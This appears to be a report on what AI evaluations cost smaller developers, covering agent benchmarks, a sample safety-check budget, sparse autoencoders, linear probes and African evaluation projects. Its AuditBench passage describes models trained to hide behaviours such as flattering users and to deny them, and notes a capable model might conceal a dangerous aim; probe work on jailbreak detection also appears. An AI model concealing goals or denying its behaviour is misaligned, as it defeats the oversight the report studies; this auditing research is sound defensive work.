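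The highest costs on the leaderboard may be unreliable. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, recalculated the costs from the leaderboard's logs of tokens, the fragments of text that providers charge for. The published and recalculated costs agreed for the typical run but sometimes differed for those with the highest published costs. One run with a published cost of $489.29 came to only $41.76, apparently because the software had counted some tokens twice.

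Sixteen runs of OpenAI's o3 model also appeared at an old price, five times the later one. The $2,829 GAIA run used o3 and may be among them, in which case it would cost about $566 at the later price. At $2,829 it was poor value, since the agent answered 28.5 per cent of the questions correctly and another agent answered 57.6 per cent for $1,686. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for research agents, avoids this problem because its software calculates every cost from one frozen price list, which makes runs from different dates comparable.

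PaperBench, which requires an agent to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, is even more expensive, at about $9,500 for one agent. Hugging Face estimates that running the model costs $400 a paper, or $8,000 in all, and that having another model grade the work costs $66 a paper, or $1,320. Each attempt also uses a graphics chip for 12 hours, which adds about $360 to the total. Many groups could not afford the full test, so OpenAI produced a shorter version that grades the code without running it and costs about $4,200.

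### Why agents cost more to test

Length is the most obvious reason. Kapoor and colleagues logged 2.5 billion tokens, an average of about 115,000 per rollout, or roughly the length of a novel. A multiple-choice question may need only a few hundred. Token prices also vary by model. At September 2025 prices, reading 115,000 tokens cost about $1.73 with Claude Opus 4.1 and about one cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

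The scaffold also affects cost, because it determines how many steps the agent takes and how much text it sends to the model at each one. Hugging Face cites a $22,000 comparison by an evaluation project called Exgentic, in which the most expensive agent configuration cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks. Kapoor and colleagues found a ninefold difference on Online Mind2Web, where one agent cost $1,577 and another cost $171 and did slightly better. They present this as an effect of the scaffold, but the agents also used different models, so the scaffold may explain only part of the difference.

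Kapoor and colleagues found that setting a model to reason for longer, which costs more, left its accuracy the same or made it worse in 21 of 36 comparisons. This is mostly good news for a smaller developer, since a cheap configuration may do as well as an expensive one. But a company testing its own product has to use the scaffold it intends to sell. If that scaffold is wasteful, every safety test of the product will be expensive.

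Some of the money is also lost to faults in the test. In three of the benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. After paying for the runs, Kapoor and colleagues discovered that one airline scaffold contained examples from the benchmark, and they had to discard those results.

Repeating the tests multiplies all of these costs. An agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so a single run cannot show how reliable it is. Hugging Face reports that on τ-bench, a family of customer-service tests, performance can drop from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when the agent has to be consistent over eight. Running everything eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, and PaperBench would cost about $76,000 for one agent.

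Safety testers have particular reason to repeat their runs because they are often looking for rare failures. If an agent leaks a customer's card number in one attempt out of eight, a single run has a seven-in-eight chance of missing the fault.

Small benchmarks also cannot confirm small differences between agents, as Srinivasan and Menzies show. Suppose two agents attempt the same *n* tasks and get different results on *m* of them, and that every difference favours the same agent. If the agents were equally good, the probability of a split this one-sided would be 2 × (1/2)^*m*. This is 6.25 per cent with five differences and 3.1 per cent with six, so it takes at least six to fall below the usual 5 per cent threshold. The smallest gap the test can confirm is therefore 6/*n*, or 12.5 percentage points for the 48 software tasks they studied.

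In practice the gap usually has to be larger, because each agent tends to solve some tasks that the other does not. On those 48 tasks, the best agent cost $170.78 and scored 14.6 points higher than one that cost $34.16, and even that difference was not statistically significant. The cheaper agent may well be worse, but the benchmark has too few tasks to be sure.

### Testing with fewer questions

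Evaluators have found ways to save a great deal on static tests, in which a model answers a list of questions. HELM, an early example, covered 30 models and 42 types of task in 2022 and cost roughly $100,000. Researchers later reanalyzed the results and found that they could cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order.

The saving is possible because many questions do little to separate good models from bad ones. A question that every model gets right, for example, doesn't help at all. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, quantifies this. In its simplest form, the information in a question is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of a correct answer. This is 0.25 for a question that a model has an even chance of getting right, but only about 0.05 for one it gets right 95 per cent of the time. Using methods of this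 kind, researchers cut MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 and still estimated a model's full score to within about 2 per cent.

Agent tests leave much less to cut. They usually have dozens or hundreds of tasks, and each remaining task still needs a full rollout. A task that is informative about agents built with one scaffold may also be uninformative about agents built with another.

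Ndzomga tried a simple rule of keeping only the tasks that 30 to 70 per cent of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44 to 70 per cent of the tasks and largely preserved the rankings. Even in the hardest test, which used a scaffold new to the method, about nine out of ten pairs of agents stayed in the right order. Hugging Face puts the saving at 2 to 3.5 times, which is slightly too high, because cutting 44 to 70 per cent of the tasks makes a test 1.8 to 3.3 times shorter.

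The cost of an evaluation can fall by a larger share than the number of tasks, because hard tasks cost more. In Srinivasan and Menzies's software data, 27 of the 48 tasks fell in the middle band and cost an average of $2.59 per attempt, against $4.38 for the 20 hardest. Keeping only the middle band would cut the number of tasks by 44 per cent and the bill by about 56 per cent.

Ndzomga's rule suits somebody who wants to rank agents, but it is less useful for safety, where a developer usually needs to know how often its model fails, not just whether it fails more often than a rival. When the scaffold changed, the shortened tests predicted actual scores much less reliably than they predicted rankings. Dropping the easy items is also risky. If nearly every model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the rule would remove that question, and a developer would not find out if its own model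 started answering it.

A developer that only wants to choose one agent from several can save more. Srinivasan and Menzies tested successive halving, which gives every candidate a small budget, drops the weaker half, and divides the next round of spending among the rest. Running all 34 software agents on all 48 tasks would have cost about $5,400. Successive halving reached the researchers' target for $354, or 6.6 per cent of that.

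The target was lenient because a choice counted as successful if the chosen agent was indistinguishable on the benchmark from the best affordable one. The method also assumed that the developer knew each task's cost in advance, and its advantage shrank without that knowledge. Still, a company choosing an agent to build on could save a good deal this way.

Evaluators could also stop a rollout once its result looks predictable. The method in *EarlyEval* (2026) can use correct answers and records of earlier agents on the same benchmark. A small company with a new test for its own product would have few such records, but might get some if other evaluators shared theirs.

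### Cheaper capability, dearer models

The cost of testing also changes from year to year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combined benchmark results with token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The cost of running the most advanced models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because they were larger and reasoned at greater length. The overall cost of a benchmark run stayed flat or increased.

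Suppose a test costs $1,000 to run on this year's best model. If both trends continued, running it next year would cost $100 to $200 on a model as good as this year's best, but $3,000 to $18,000 on next year's best model.

These rates are approximate, and the one for software tasks is based on only 21 prices. Prices also fell very unevenly. On a set of difficult science questions, they fell 31-fold a year among the highest-scoring models but only 1.7-fold among the lowest-scoring. A developer who needed only a modest model would have seen prices fall much more slowly than the headline rate.

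Newer estimates also show costs falling. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, from August 2026, suggests a 30-fold fall in the previous year. It is a post on a consultancy's blog and therefore weaker evidence, but it gives no sign of a slowdown.

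Prices for the newest models have moved in both directions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, reported in September that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task at its highest setting, 20 per cent more than Fable 5. The next setting down cost $2.72 and scored one point lower. In November, Artificial Analysis found Google's Gemini 4 Neon slightly better than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 per cent cheaper per task.

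A full run of the company's index costs more. The Decoder reports $9,940 for Fable 5 and $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8. The actual costs may be lower, because Artificial Analysis changed its method in June to account for cached input, which is text the provider has already processed and charges less to read again.

Much cheaper models score only somewhat lower. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced a chart from the same index showing that DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 50 at about $0.028 per task, while the models that beat it cost between $0.40 and $3. Fable 5.1 scored 66 at its highest setting, for more than 130 times the price. A smaller developer will therefore pay much less every time it runs an evaluation if it builds on a cheap model rather than the most advanced one.

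In his talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) drew a more worrying conclusion from the same two trends. He estimated that the price falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and guessed that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars annually. If nobody pays for it, he argued, society may be unprepared when those capabilities become cheap. If smaller developers waited for the price to drop, they could afford the testing, but by then anyone who wanted to misuse the capability could afford it too.

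### What safety tests cost

Few prices for safety tests have been published. There seems to be no dollar figure for refusal tests, which measure how often a model declines harmful requests, or for automated red-teaming, in which one model generates attacks on another. But two studies show how large a respectable refusal or safety test might be.

In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2026) used 250 automatically written prompts to test whether the models complied with 10 safety policies, on subjects such as self-harm, hate speech and impersonation. Another model marked the 5,000 responses as safe or unsafe. Contreras dropped 24 prompts that were marked inconsistently, and one person then checked 226 of the remaining answers. The automatic marks matched that person's 93 per cent of the time, but the marking model missed about 9 per cent of the unsafe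 answers. Contreras works for Aymara, the company that sells the testing software, so an outside check would be welcome.

The test was too small to distinguish the models. Average scores ranged from 52.4 to 86.2 per cent, but no two models differed significantly after Contreras corrected for the number of comparisons.

In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) calculated in advance that they needed at least 197 questions from each benchmark to detect a small difference in accuracy. By their definition, a fall from 90 per cent to about 83 per cent is small. They ran every question three times under each set of conditions, and in one condition up to 21 per cent of the questions received inconsistent answers. They also warned that the cost of large-scale testing puts independent evaluation out of reach for researchers with few resources.

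The closest published prices for dangerous-capability tests, which look for abilities that could cause serious harm, are for benchmarks of AI research. Safety researchers study this ability because a model that can do AI research might speed up the development of more powerful models. RE-Bench, from the evaluation organisation METR, has seven research problems, each with a limit of eight hours on one to six H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. One pass through all seven takes 56 to 336 chip-hours. At Hugging Face's assumed rental price of $2.50 per H100-hour, that costs $140 to $840, excluding any charge for the agent's own model or for repeated attempts.

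MLE-Bench is more expensive. It consists of 75 machine-learning competitions, each run for 24 hours on a smaller chip, so the hardware alone costs $2,700 at $1.50 an hour. A single run with OpenAI's o1-preview costs about $5,500. Nobody has a general method for compressing such tests, because the agent has to train real models and that training can't be shortened.

Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks need different experts and equipment, so they may cost more or less than this. RE-Bench and MLE-Bench give little indication of the price.

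### A budget for one adapted model

A modest safety check can still be priced. Suppose a company has trained an open-weight model further on its own data and can run it on one H100. To find out whether the extra training has weakened the model's safety behaviour, it tests the original and adapted versions side by side. The quantities below are illustrative assumptions unless a source is named.

The refusal test has ten sets of 200 prompts, close to the minimum that Encarnación and colleagues calculated. Nine sets contain harmful requests, and the tenth contains harmless requests that look harmful, to catch a model that has started to refuse too much. The company takes the prompts from free public collections and runs each one three times on both versions, which produces 12,000 answers.

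For the red-teaming, another model makes 20 attempts at each of 100 harmful goals, again on each version, or 4,000 attempts in total. The agent test runs each of 50 tasks three times on each version. The company pays a commercial model to write the attacks and mark the answers, at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, the prices The Decoder gives for Opus 4.8.

| Item | Working | Cost |
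|---|---|---|
| Running both versions | 16,000 answers of 500 tokens, at 1,000 tokens a second, take 2.2 hours; allow 10 hours for loading and repeats, at $2.50 an hour | $25 |
| Marking the refusal test | 12,000 answers, with 800 tokens read and 100 written for each | $78 |
| Red-teaming | 4,000 attempts, with 2,300 tokens read and 600 written for each, including the marking | $106 |
| Agent test | 300 rollouts at the leaderboard's average of $1.84 | $552 |
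| Staff | 60 hours at $60 an hour | $3,600 |
| **Total** | | **$4,361** |

The staff time includes 40 hours to set up the three tests. This assumes that the company uses ready-made tools, since Kapoor and colleagues found that preparing a single benchmark could take a person-week before their software reduced it to hours. Another 10 hours are for one person to check 600 answers to the refusal test at a minute each. That is 5 per cent of the answers, the same share that Contreras checked. The last 10 hours are for reading the failures and deciding what to do about them.

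Computing and model use cost only $761, and the agent test accounts for nearly three-quarters of that. Without it, they would cost about $209, which many small firms could afford. The estimate of $1.84 per rollout is probably too high for a model that the company runs itself, because it is based on 2025 prices for commercial models. But running each task eight times instead of three would raise the cost of the agent test to $1,472.

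Other assumptions could raise or lower the total. If the marking model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each answer to the refusal test, the cost of that item would rise from $78 to $348. A commercial model might also refuse to write attacks, in which case the company would have to run an open-weight one. Wages make the largest difference. The whole check would cost $2,561 at $30 an hour and $9,761 with a consultant at $150 an hour.

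Even if everything went well, a check with 200 prompts in a set would probably miss a fall of two or three percentage points, and mistakes by the marking model could hide a larger one. The budget also includes no dangerous-capability test. A single run of MLE-Bench costs about $5,500, which would more than double the budget.

The Alma-Ata delegates asked what a community could afford to maintain. A company that updates its model every month faces the same question, because it has to pay for a new check each time. Each check after the first would cost about $380 in computing and model use, since the company already has results for the original version. The total for the first year would be roughly $4,900, not including the work of reading the answers every month.

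## Cost accounts: what it takes to look inside a model

The $4,361 safety check covers only what a model writes. To see what happens inside the model, a developer also needs interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders are among the best known of these, and one for a single layer of a fairly small model costs about as much as a meal for two. Their reputation for being expensive comes from complete sets that cover every layer of a model.

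### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each one may respond to many unrelated subjects. Researchers suspect that the model represents far more features than there are numbers in the list, but uses only a few features at a time. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) gives the example of a model that draws on the concept of relativity for a question about Einstein, but probably not for a text about omelettes.

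A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to separate this mixture. Researchers train it in four steps:

1. They run the model on a large amount of text and record one layer's activity for each token, as a list of numbers *x*.
2. An encoder turns *x* into a much longer list *f*, with one number for each feature. Nearly all of these numbers are zero.
3. A decoder uses *f* to rebuild an approximation of the original list, *x̂*.
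4. The training software compares *x̂* with *x* and adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the error while keeping most features inactive.

In symbols, the encoder and decoder are:

*f* = σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

Training looks for the values of *W*₁, *W*₂, *b*₁ and *b*₂ that give the lowest average loss:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁

The function σ sets negative values to zero. The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, and ‖*f*‖₁ is the sum of the feature values. The number λ sets how heavily the loss penalises active features. If λ is 0.01, a version with an error of 2 and feature values that add up to 100 has a loss of 3. A version with a smaller error of 1.5 but feature values that add up to 200 has a loss of 3.5, so training favours the first. Some newer designs penalise the number of active features instead of the sum of their values.

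Researchers don't specify in advance which features the autoencoder should learn, so they have to work out afterwards what each one means, usually by reading passages in which it is active.

### The cost of one layer

The table gives the estimated cost of one autoencoder for one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model. The model has 32 layers, each 4,096 numbers wide. The developer trains the autoencoder on one billion tokens to find 65,536 features.

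| Item | Working | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activity | 10⁹ tokens × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes | 8.2 terabytes |
| Size of the autoencoder | 2 × 4,096 × 65,536 weights, plus a few constants | 537 million parameters |
| Running the model | 2 × 8 × 10⁹ parameters × 10⁹ tokens = 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations | 11.1 H100-hours |
| Training the autoencoder | 6 × 5.37 × 10⁸ parameters × 10⁹ tokens = 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations | 2.2 H100-hours |
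| **Total computing** | | **13.3 H100-hours, or about $33** |

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Training takes about six, because the software also has to calculate how to change each parameter. The estimate assumes the chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum, and uses the earlier rental price of $2.50 an hour.

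Running the model itself takes most of the time. A developer interested in a middle layer could stop each run halfway through the model and save more than five hours. Using eight billion tokens, a common quantity in the large public sets, would raise the cost to about $267.

Published projects suggest that the estimate is realistic. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on models of 2 and 8 billion parameters, using a single A100, an older and slower Nvidia chip. Each autoencoder took about 12 hours to train on 500 million tokens. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) also reports training on one chip per 8-billion-parameter model, and *DLM-Scope* (2026) used one H100 for a model of that size, with 150 million tokens for each autoencoder.

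Storing the 8.2 terabytes of recorded activity may be more of a nuisance than the computing. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found in *Gemma Scope* that keeping recordings on disk for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than running the model again, but they had Google's infrastructure and reused the recordings many times. A small developer renting storage at, say, $20 per terabyte a month would pay $164 to keep the data for a month, but only about $28 to run the model again. It would probably do better to train the autoencoder while the model runs and keep no recordings. The finished autoencoder takes up about one gigabyte, so it is easy to share.

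Wages would soon exceed any of these amounts. An eight-hour day at the $60 an hour assumed earlier costs $480, and someone new to the method would need much longer.

### A full set for a large model

One layer shows only part of what a model does, so researchers need an autoencoder at every layer to follow a computation through the model. For the example model, one run could supply the activity for all 32 layers, and the whole set of autoencoders would take about 83 H100-hours, or $207. Actual sets cost far more because their makers use more text, record activity at several points within each layer, and try several autoencoder sizes and levels of sparsity.

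Gemma Scope, the set of autoencoders that Lieberum and colleagues built, covers Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models. It includes every layer of the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders, and the total is over 2,000 counting the versions with different sparsity. The work used more than 20 per cent of the compute that went into GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, and about 20 pebibytes (22.5 million gigabytes) of stored activity. Google DeepMind also put the compute at about 15 per cent of that used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

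Training GPT-3 took roughly 3.1 × 10²³ operations. At the speed assumed above, a fifth of that would take about 44,000 H100-hours and cost about $110,000. This is more than 3,000 times the cost of the single layer, and it excludes storage and salaries. Few small companies could justify the expense, but a government institute or a group of universities could.

For the next, larger set, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data, nearly five times as much as before, and trained over a trillion parameters in total, according to its paper *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). Those parameters would make up about 1,900 autoencoders of the size in the example. The set covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

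*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also includes tools that track features across several layers at once. Without optimisation, the computing they require grows with the square of the number of layers, so eight times as many layers would take 64 times the work. Specialised software made the growth roughly proportional to the number of layers, but the release has tools spanning all layers only for the two smallest models.

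Alibaba's Qwen team published *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers every layer of seven Qwen models with up to 35 billion parameters, using two autoencoders per layer, or 544 in all. One of the seven is very close to the worked example, with 8 billion parameters, layers 4,096 numbers wide and about 64,000 features.

A separate group with members at Alibaba had fewer resources. For *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on 14 Nvidia H20 chips. They covered every layer of models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but only the first nine of the 36 layers in the 8-billion-parameter model. They call a comprehensive set for large models "highly resource-intensive". A smaller developer that has trained its own model would have the same difficulty, since no published set of autoencoders will fit that model.

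### Using somebody else's set

Developers who build on Gemma or Qwen can avoid most of these costs. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the download page for one of the Gemma 3 models, shows how to load an autoencoder with a few lines of Python and SAELens, a free software library. It recommends medium-sized autoencoders for most purposes. Some notebooks run in a web browser, and the website Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration for people who only want to look at features.

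To study its own prompts, a developer also has to run the language model. At two bytes per parameter, a 4-billion-parameter model takes about 8 gigabytes of memory, which an ordinary gaming graphics card can hold. But Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* warns that tracing how features interact across layers can take a great deal of computing on the bigger models, and suggests using the smallest autoencoders for it.

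Licences are unlikely to be a serious obstacle, although a model and its autoencoders may have different ones. Google lets anyone reuse the Gemma autoencoders with attribution, but the Gemma models have their own terms of use. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists a custom licence for Meta's Llama models and the permissive Apache 2.0 licence for several Qwen3 models.

The main limitation is that an autoencoder fits one layer of one model. If a developer trains the model further, its activity changes and the published features may no longer match. But in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope, found that for chat models, adjusting an existing autoencoder with a small amount of chat data worked about as well as training a new one. The same approach would probably suit a company with a modestly adapted model, but a heavily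 retrained model might need more work.

### Models that outsiders cannot open

All of this requires the model's weights, which a company renting a hosted model does not have. Without them, the company can't record the internal activity that an autoencoder takes as input, and an autoencoder trained on a different model would not work. Researchers have trained autoencoders on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4, but Lieberum and colleagues point out that autoencoders for proprietary models are harder for other researchers to build on.

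Cheaper interpretability methods do not solve the problem, because they need the same activity from inside the model. The $33 estimate is therefore irrelevant to a company whose product runs on a hosted model. The company could switch to an open-weight model, but it would then have to run the model and its safeguards itself, and the product might get worse.

Such a company can still use an open model to inspect its data. Smith and colleagues suggest running a dataset through Gemma 2 and looking at which features are active, to find faults in the data before training a different model on it. This may reveal a problem in the company's examples, but it doesn't show how the hosted model works.

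### People who can judge a feature

Someone also has to label each feature and check that the label is accurate. Researchers now often use language models for both jobs. A model reads passages in which the feature is active and writes a short description. A model then uses that description to predict which of several new passages will activate the feature, and the description is scored by how often the predictions are right. This is much cheaper than paying people, and McDougall and colleagues used such a system instead of human raters. They also say there is no agreement on how to measure the quality of an autoencoder.

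A good interpretability score can be misleading. Korznikov and colleagues built autoencoders with part of the network fixed at random values or kept close to them. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and came almost as close on other standard tests. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem when the language model itself is random rather than trained.

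Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial data from 3,200 known features, so that they could check how many the autoencoders recovered. In the more realistic of two versions, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. They missed the rare features. This is worrying for safety, because a dangerous behaviour may well be rare.

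Smith and colleagues needed human judgement to catch a misleading result when they looked for features that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. One of the best-scoring features responded to question marks, and it scored well because only the harmless collection contained questions. A developer who trusted the score would have built a detector for question marks instead of harmful requests. The researchers noticed because they read the examples, knew where the data came from and were suspicious of an easy success. A small company may have nobody with that experience, and downloading a better autoencoder will not make up for the lack of it.

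### Cheaper ways to find a known harm

Whether a smaller developer loses any safety by going without autoencoders depends on its alternatives. The main one is a linear probe, a classifier trained on a model's internal activity. It multiplies each number in the activity by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to classify the input, for example as a harmful or harmless request. For a layer 4,096 numbers wide, a probe has 4,097 parameters, while the autoencoder in the example has about 130,000 times as many. With 1,000 labelled prompts of 1,000 tokens each, an H100 could collect the activity needed to train the probe from the 8-billion-parameter model in under a minute.

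Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared autoencoders with simple methods on 113 classification tasks. For each task, they chose the best method using one set of data and tested it on another. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an autoencoder for only 14 tasks, and including autoencoders among the options made the average result slightly worse. Including them did not improve the average result when data was scarce or unbalanced, or when some labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for instance in language, autoencoders often did worse than an ordinary probe.

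Smith and colleagues studied a task more directly relevant to safety, detecting harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). They trained probes on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. The score was the chance that a probe ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Linear probes scored 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature did worse even on the training data. Probes that used about 20 features fitted the training data well but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks.

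Part of the reason is that autoencoders discard information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activity *x̂* instead of the original, its score on the new jailbreaks fell by about 0.05.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to autoencoders, since the researchers had used them to find the question-mark problem and clean the data before training the linear probes. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in their own datasets with simpler methods. Two of them had also worked on Gemma Scope, so the two studies are not fully independent. Still, the negative findings are more convincing because they come from researchers who had put so much work into autoencoders and had good reason to hope for a better result.

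Other studies have reported an advantage for autoencoders, but some of it seems to come from the choice of baseline. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that one favourable comparison gave the simpler method the model's ordinary activity from only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let that method use the whole text, much of the advantage disappeared. The survey adds that the studies also differed in other ways, so the baseline may not explain the whole difference.

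There may be a cheaper alternative to autoencoders, even for finding readable features. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares autoencoders with components that a language model already contains, which need no extra training.

A developer with an open-weight model and a specific harm in mind therefore loses little by using a linear probe. Smith and colleagues recommend probes as monitors for unsafe behaviour because they need little extra computation, since they read activity the model already produces while answering. The developer needs labelled examples of the harm to train the probe, which detects only what it has been trained to detect.

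### Hidden behaviour and stronger models

The case for using autoencoders is stronger when nobody knows what to look for. Smith and colleagues moved their research away from improving them, but still expected them to help with unexplained failures and with auditing. *Qwen-Scope* describes one such failure, in which a Qwen model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team found a highly active feature associated with Chinese text, and when they suppressed it while the model was writing, the Chinese disappeared. A small company with the same fault in its product could try this without retraining the model.

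A systematic test was less encouraging than that one success. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to deny them when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model with various tools and made ten guesses about the behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. It used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, and used no information from inside the target. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

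Some other interpretability tools did help on one group of models that were easier to audit. The average success rate there was 46.9 per cent with the five internal tools, compared with 40.2 per cent for conversation. The gains did not carry over to models with stronger training against confession, where tools that had helped before often made the results worse. This was partly because the agent sometimes ignored useful evidence or could not tell it from noise, so a skilled person might have done better with the same tools.

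A small developer can use the successful tool without access to the model's weights, but must be able to submit text without the usual chat format, which a hosted service may not allow.

Researchers who expect interpretability to matter more in future argue that today's models are easy to test from outside, whereas a more capable model might hide a dangerous aim so well that no conversation would reveal it but still leave traces in its internal activity. Google DeepMind also argues for studying large models, because some behaviours appear only at scale. Its example is a 27-billion-parameter model that helped to discover a possible route to a cancer treatment, although the company had not trained Gemma Scope 2 on that model. The example shows that larger models can do new things, but not that autoencoders would explain them.

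The AuditBench results count somewhat against this argument, since the internal tools became less useful as the models got better at concealment. But they don't settle it, because the researchers had trained the models to play a part, and a model that developed a hidden aim by itself might be different. They also gave the agent autoencoder results from only one layer and 50 general prompts. Better autoencoders might also change the results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which discusses the tests on 113 tasks, acknowledges that a future form might be useful even if current ones are not.

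If interpretability becomes essential for the strongest models, small developers will depend heavily on the companies that own those models, because they hold the weights and employ many of the people who can interpret the results. A developer renting such a model would need its owner, or an auditor with access, to examine it and report the findings.

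## Case studies: who designs evaluations and who can run them

Outside examiners also depend on other people. Often one organisation decides what a test covers and how to score it, and another supplies the computers, money and access to the model. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked at who controlled the design and the resources in twelve African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises. They found that African researchers often contributed a good deal to an evaluation without being able to run or repeat it.

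### Design authority and infrastructure authority

Design authority is the power to decide what an evaluation tests and how to score it. An institute may set the rules, such as what counts as harm and which measures to use, or it may only contribute tasks, data or languages under somebody else's rules. Infrastructure authority is control of the compute, data, funding and model access that an evaluation needs. Adan and colleagues say a team has this authority if it controls these resources for as long as its funding lasts and no provider can withdraw them at will. They therefore treat a charitable grant as the team's own money, but free credit from a cloud company as giving the team only partial control.

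They then rated how independent the African participants were. A team with "minimal" independence contributes content but cannot run or continue the evaluation. A team with "partial" independence controls the design and publication but relies on infrastructure that somebody could take away. A team with "high" independence controls all three and lacks only resources.

The search covered November 2022 to December 2025 and produced more than 200 candidate sources, of which twelve projects met the criteria. Three researchers coded every project separately from public documents and settled their disagreements by discussion. They found three patterns:

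- In extractive collaboration, African participants supply data, labour or some of the tasks, while outside institutions control the infrastructure and most or all of the design.
- In dependent innovation, an African team designs the evaluation but has no infrastructure of its own.
- In constrained independence, an African team designs the evaluation and controls at least part of the infrastructure, but is short of money or staff.

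| Project | Subject | Design | Infrastructure | Independence | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual joint exercise | Kenya's part in safety tests in ten languages | External | External | None | Extractive |
| Agent joint exercise | Kenya's part in tests of AI agents | Partial | External | Minimal | Extractive |
| Georgia Tech and Google Research | Cultural bias in medical models | External | External | Not assessed | Extractive |
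| Barcelona | Fetal ultrasound images | External | External | Not assessed | Extractive |
| Uhura | Science questions and truthfulness in six African languages | African-led | External | Partial | Dependent |
| AfroBench | 15 tasks across 64 African languages | African-led | External | Partial | Dependent |
| IrokoBench | Three tasks in 17 African languages | African-led | External | Partial | Dependent |
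| Qhala | Critique of an OpenAI medical benchmark | African-led | None used | Of the critique only | Dependent |
| Rwandan review | Studies of AI in African universities | African-led | None used | Of the analysis only | Dependent |
| Lelapa | A small language model for African languages | African-led | Partial | Partial | Constrained |
| Sunbird | Speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu | African-led | African-led | High | Constrained |
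| SAfriSenti | Sentiment in tweets in five southern African languages | African-led | African-led | High | Constrained |

Teams with only design authority reached partial independence at most. Only Sunbird and SAfriSenti, which held both kinds of authority, reached the high level. SAfriSenti did so without dedicated funding, using university computers and some paid cloud services, but it relied on volunteers to label the tweets.

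Adan and colleagues warn that part of this link follows from their definitions, because they define independence partly as being able to run and repeat tests. They still present the limit on design authority as a finding from the cases. That is hard to accept, because their coding rules give a "partial" score to any team that designs and publishes its own work on infrastructure that can be withdrawn. Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench therefore could not have scored higher, however freely their teams worked.

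The cases record how often different groups hold the authority to design an evaluation and the authority to run it, and what happens when they do. Adan and colleagues report no provider cutting off one of these teams or stopping it from publishing. The Uhura team, from the African language research community Masakhane, tested OpenAI's models using free credits from OpenAI and had several OpenAI employees among its authors, but it published independently. Problems are more likely when a new model appears after the credits have run out. None of the five benchmarking projects, including the two most independent, had documented any computing resources beyond the current project.

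Some of the classifications are debatable. Lelapa ran on free Microsoft credits and counts as partly in control of its infrastructure, but AfroBench, which ran on credits from Google and OpenAI, does not. Counting AfroBench as partly in control too would change its pattern but leave its independence at "partial".

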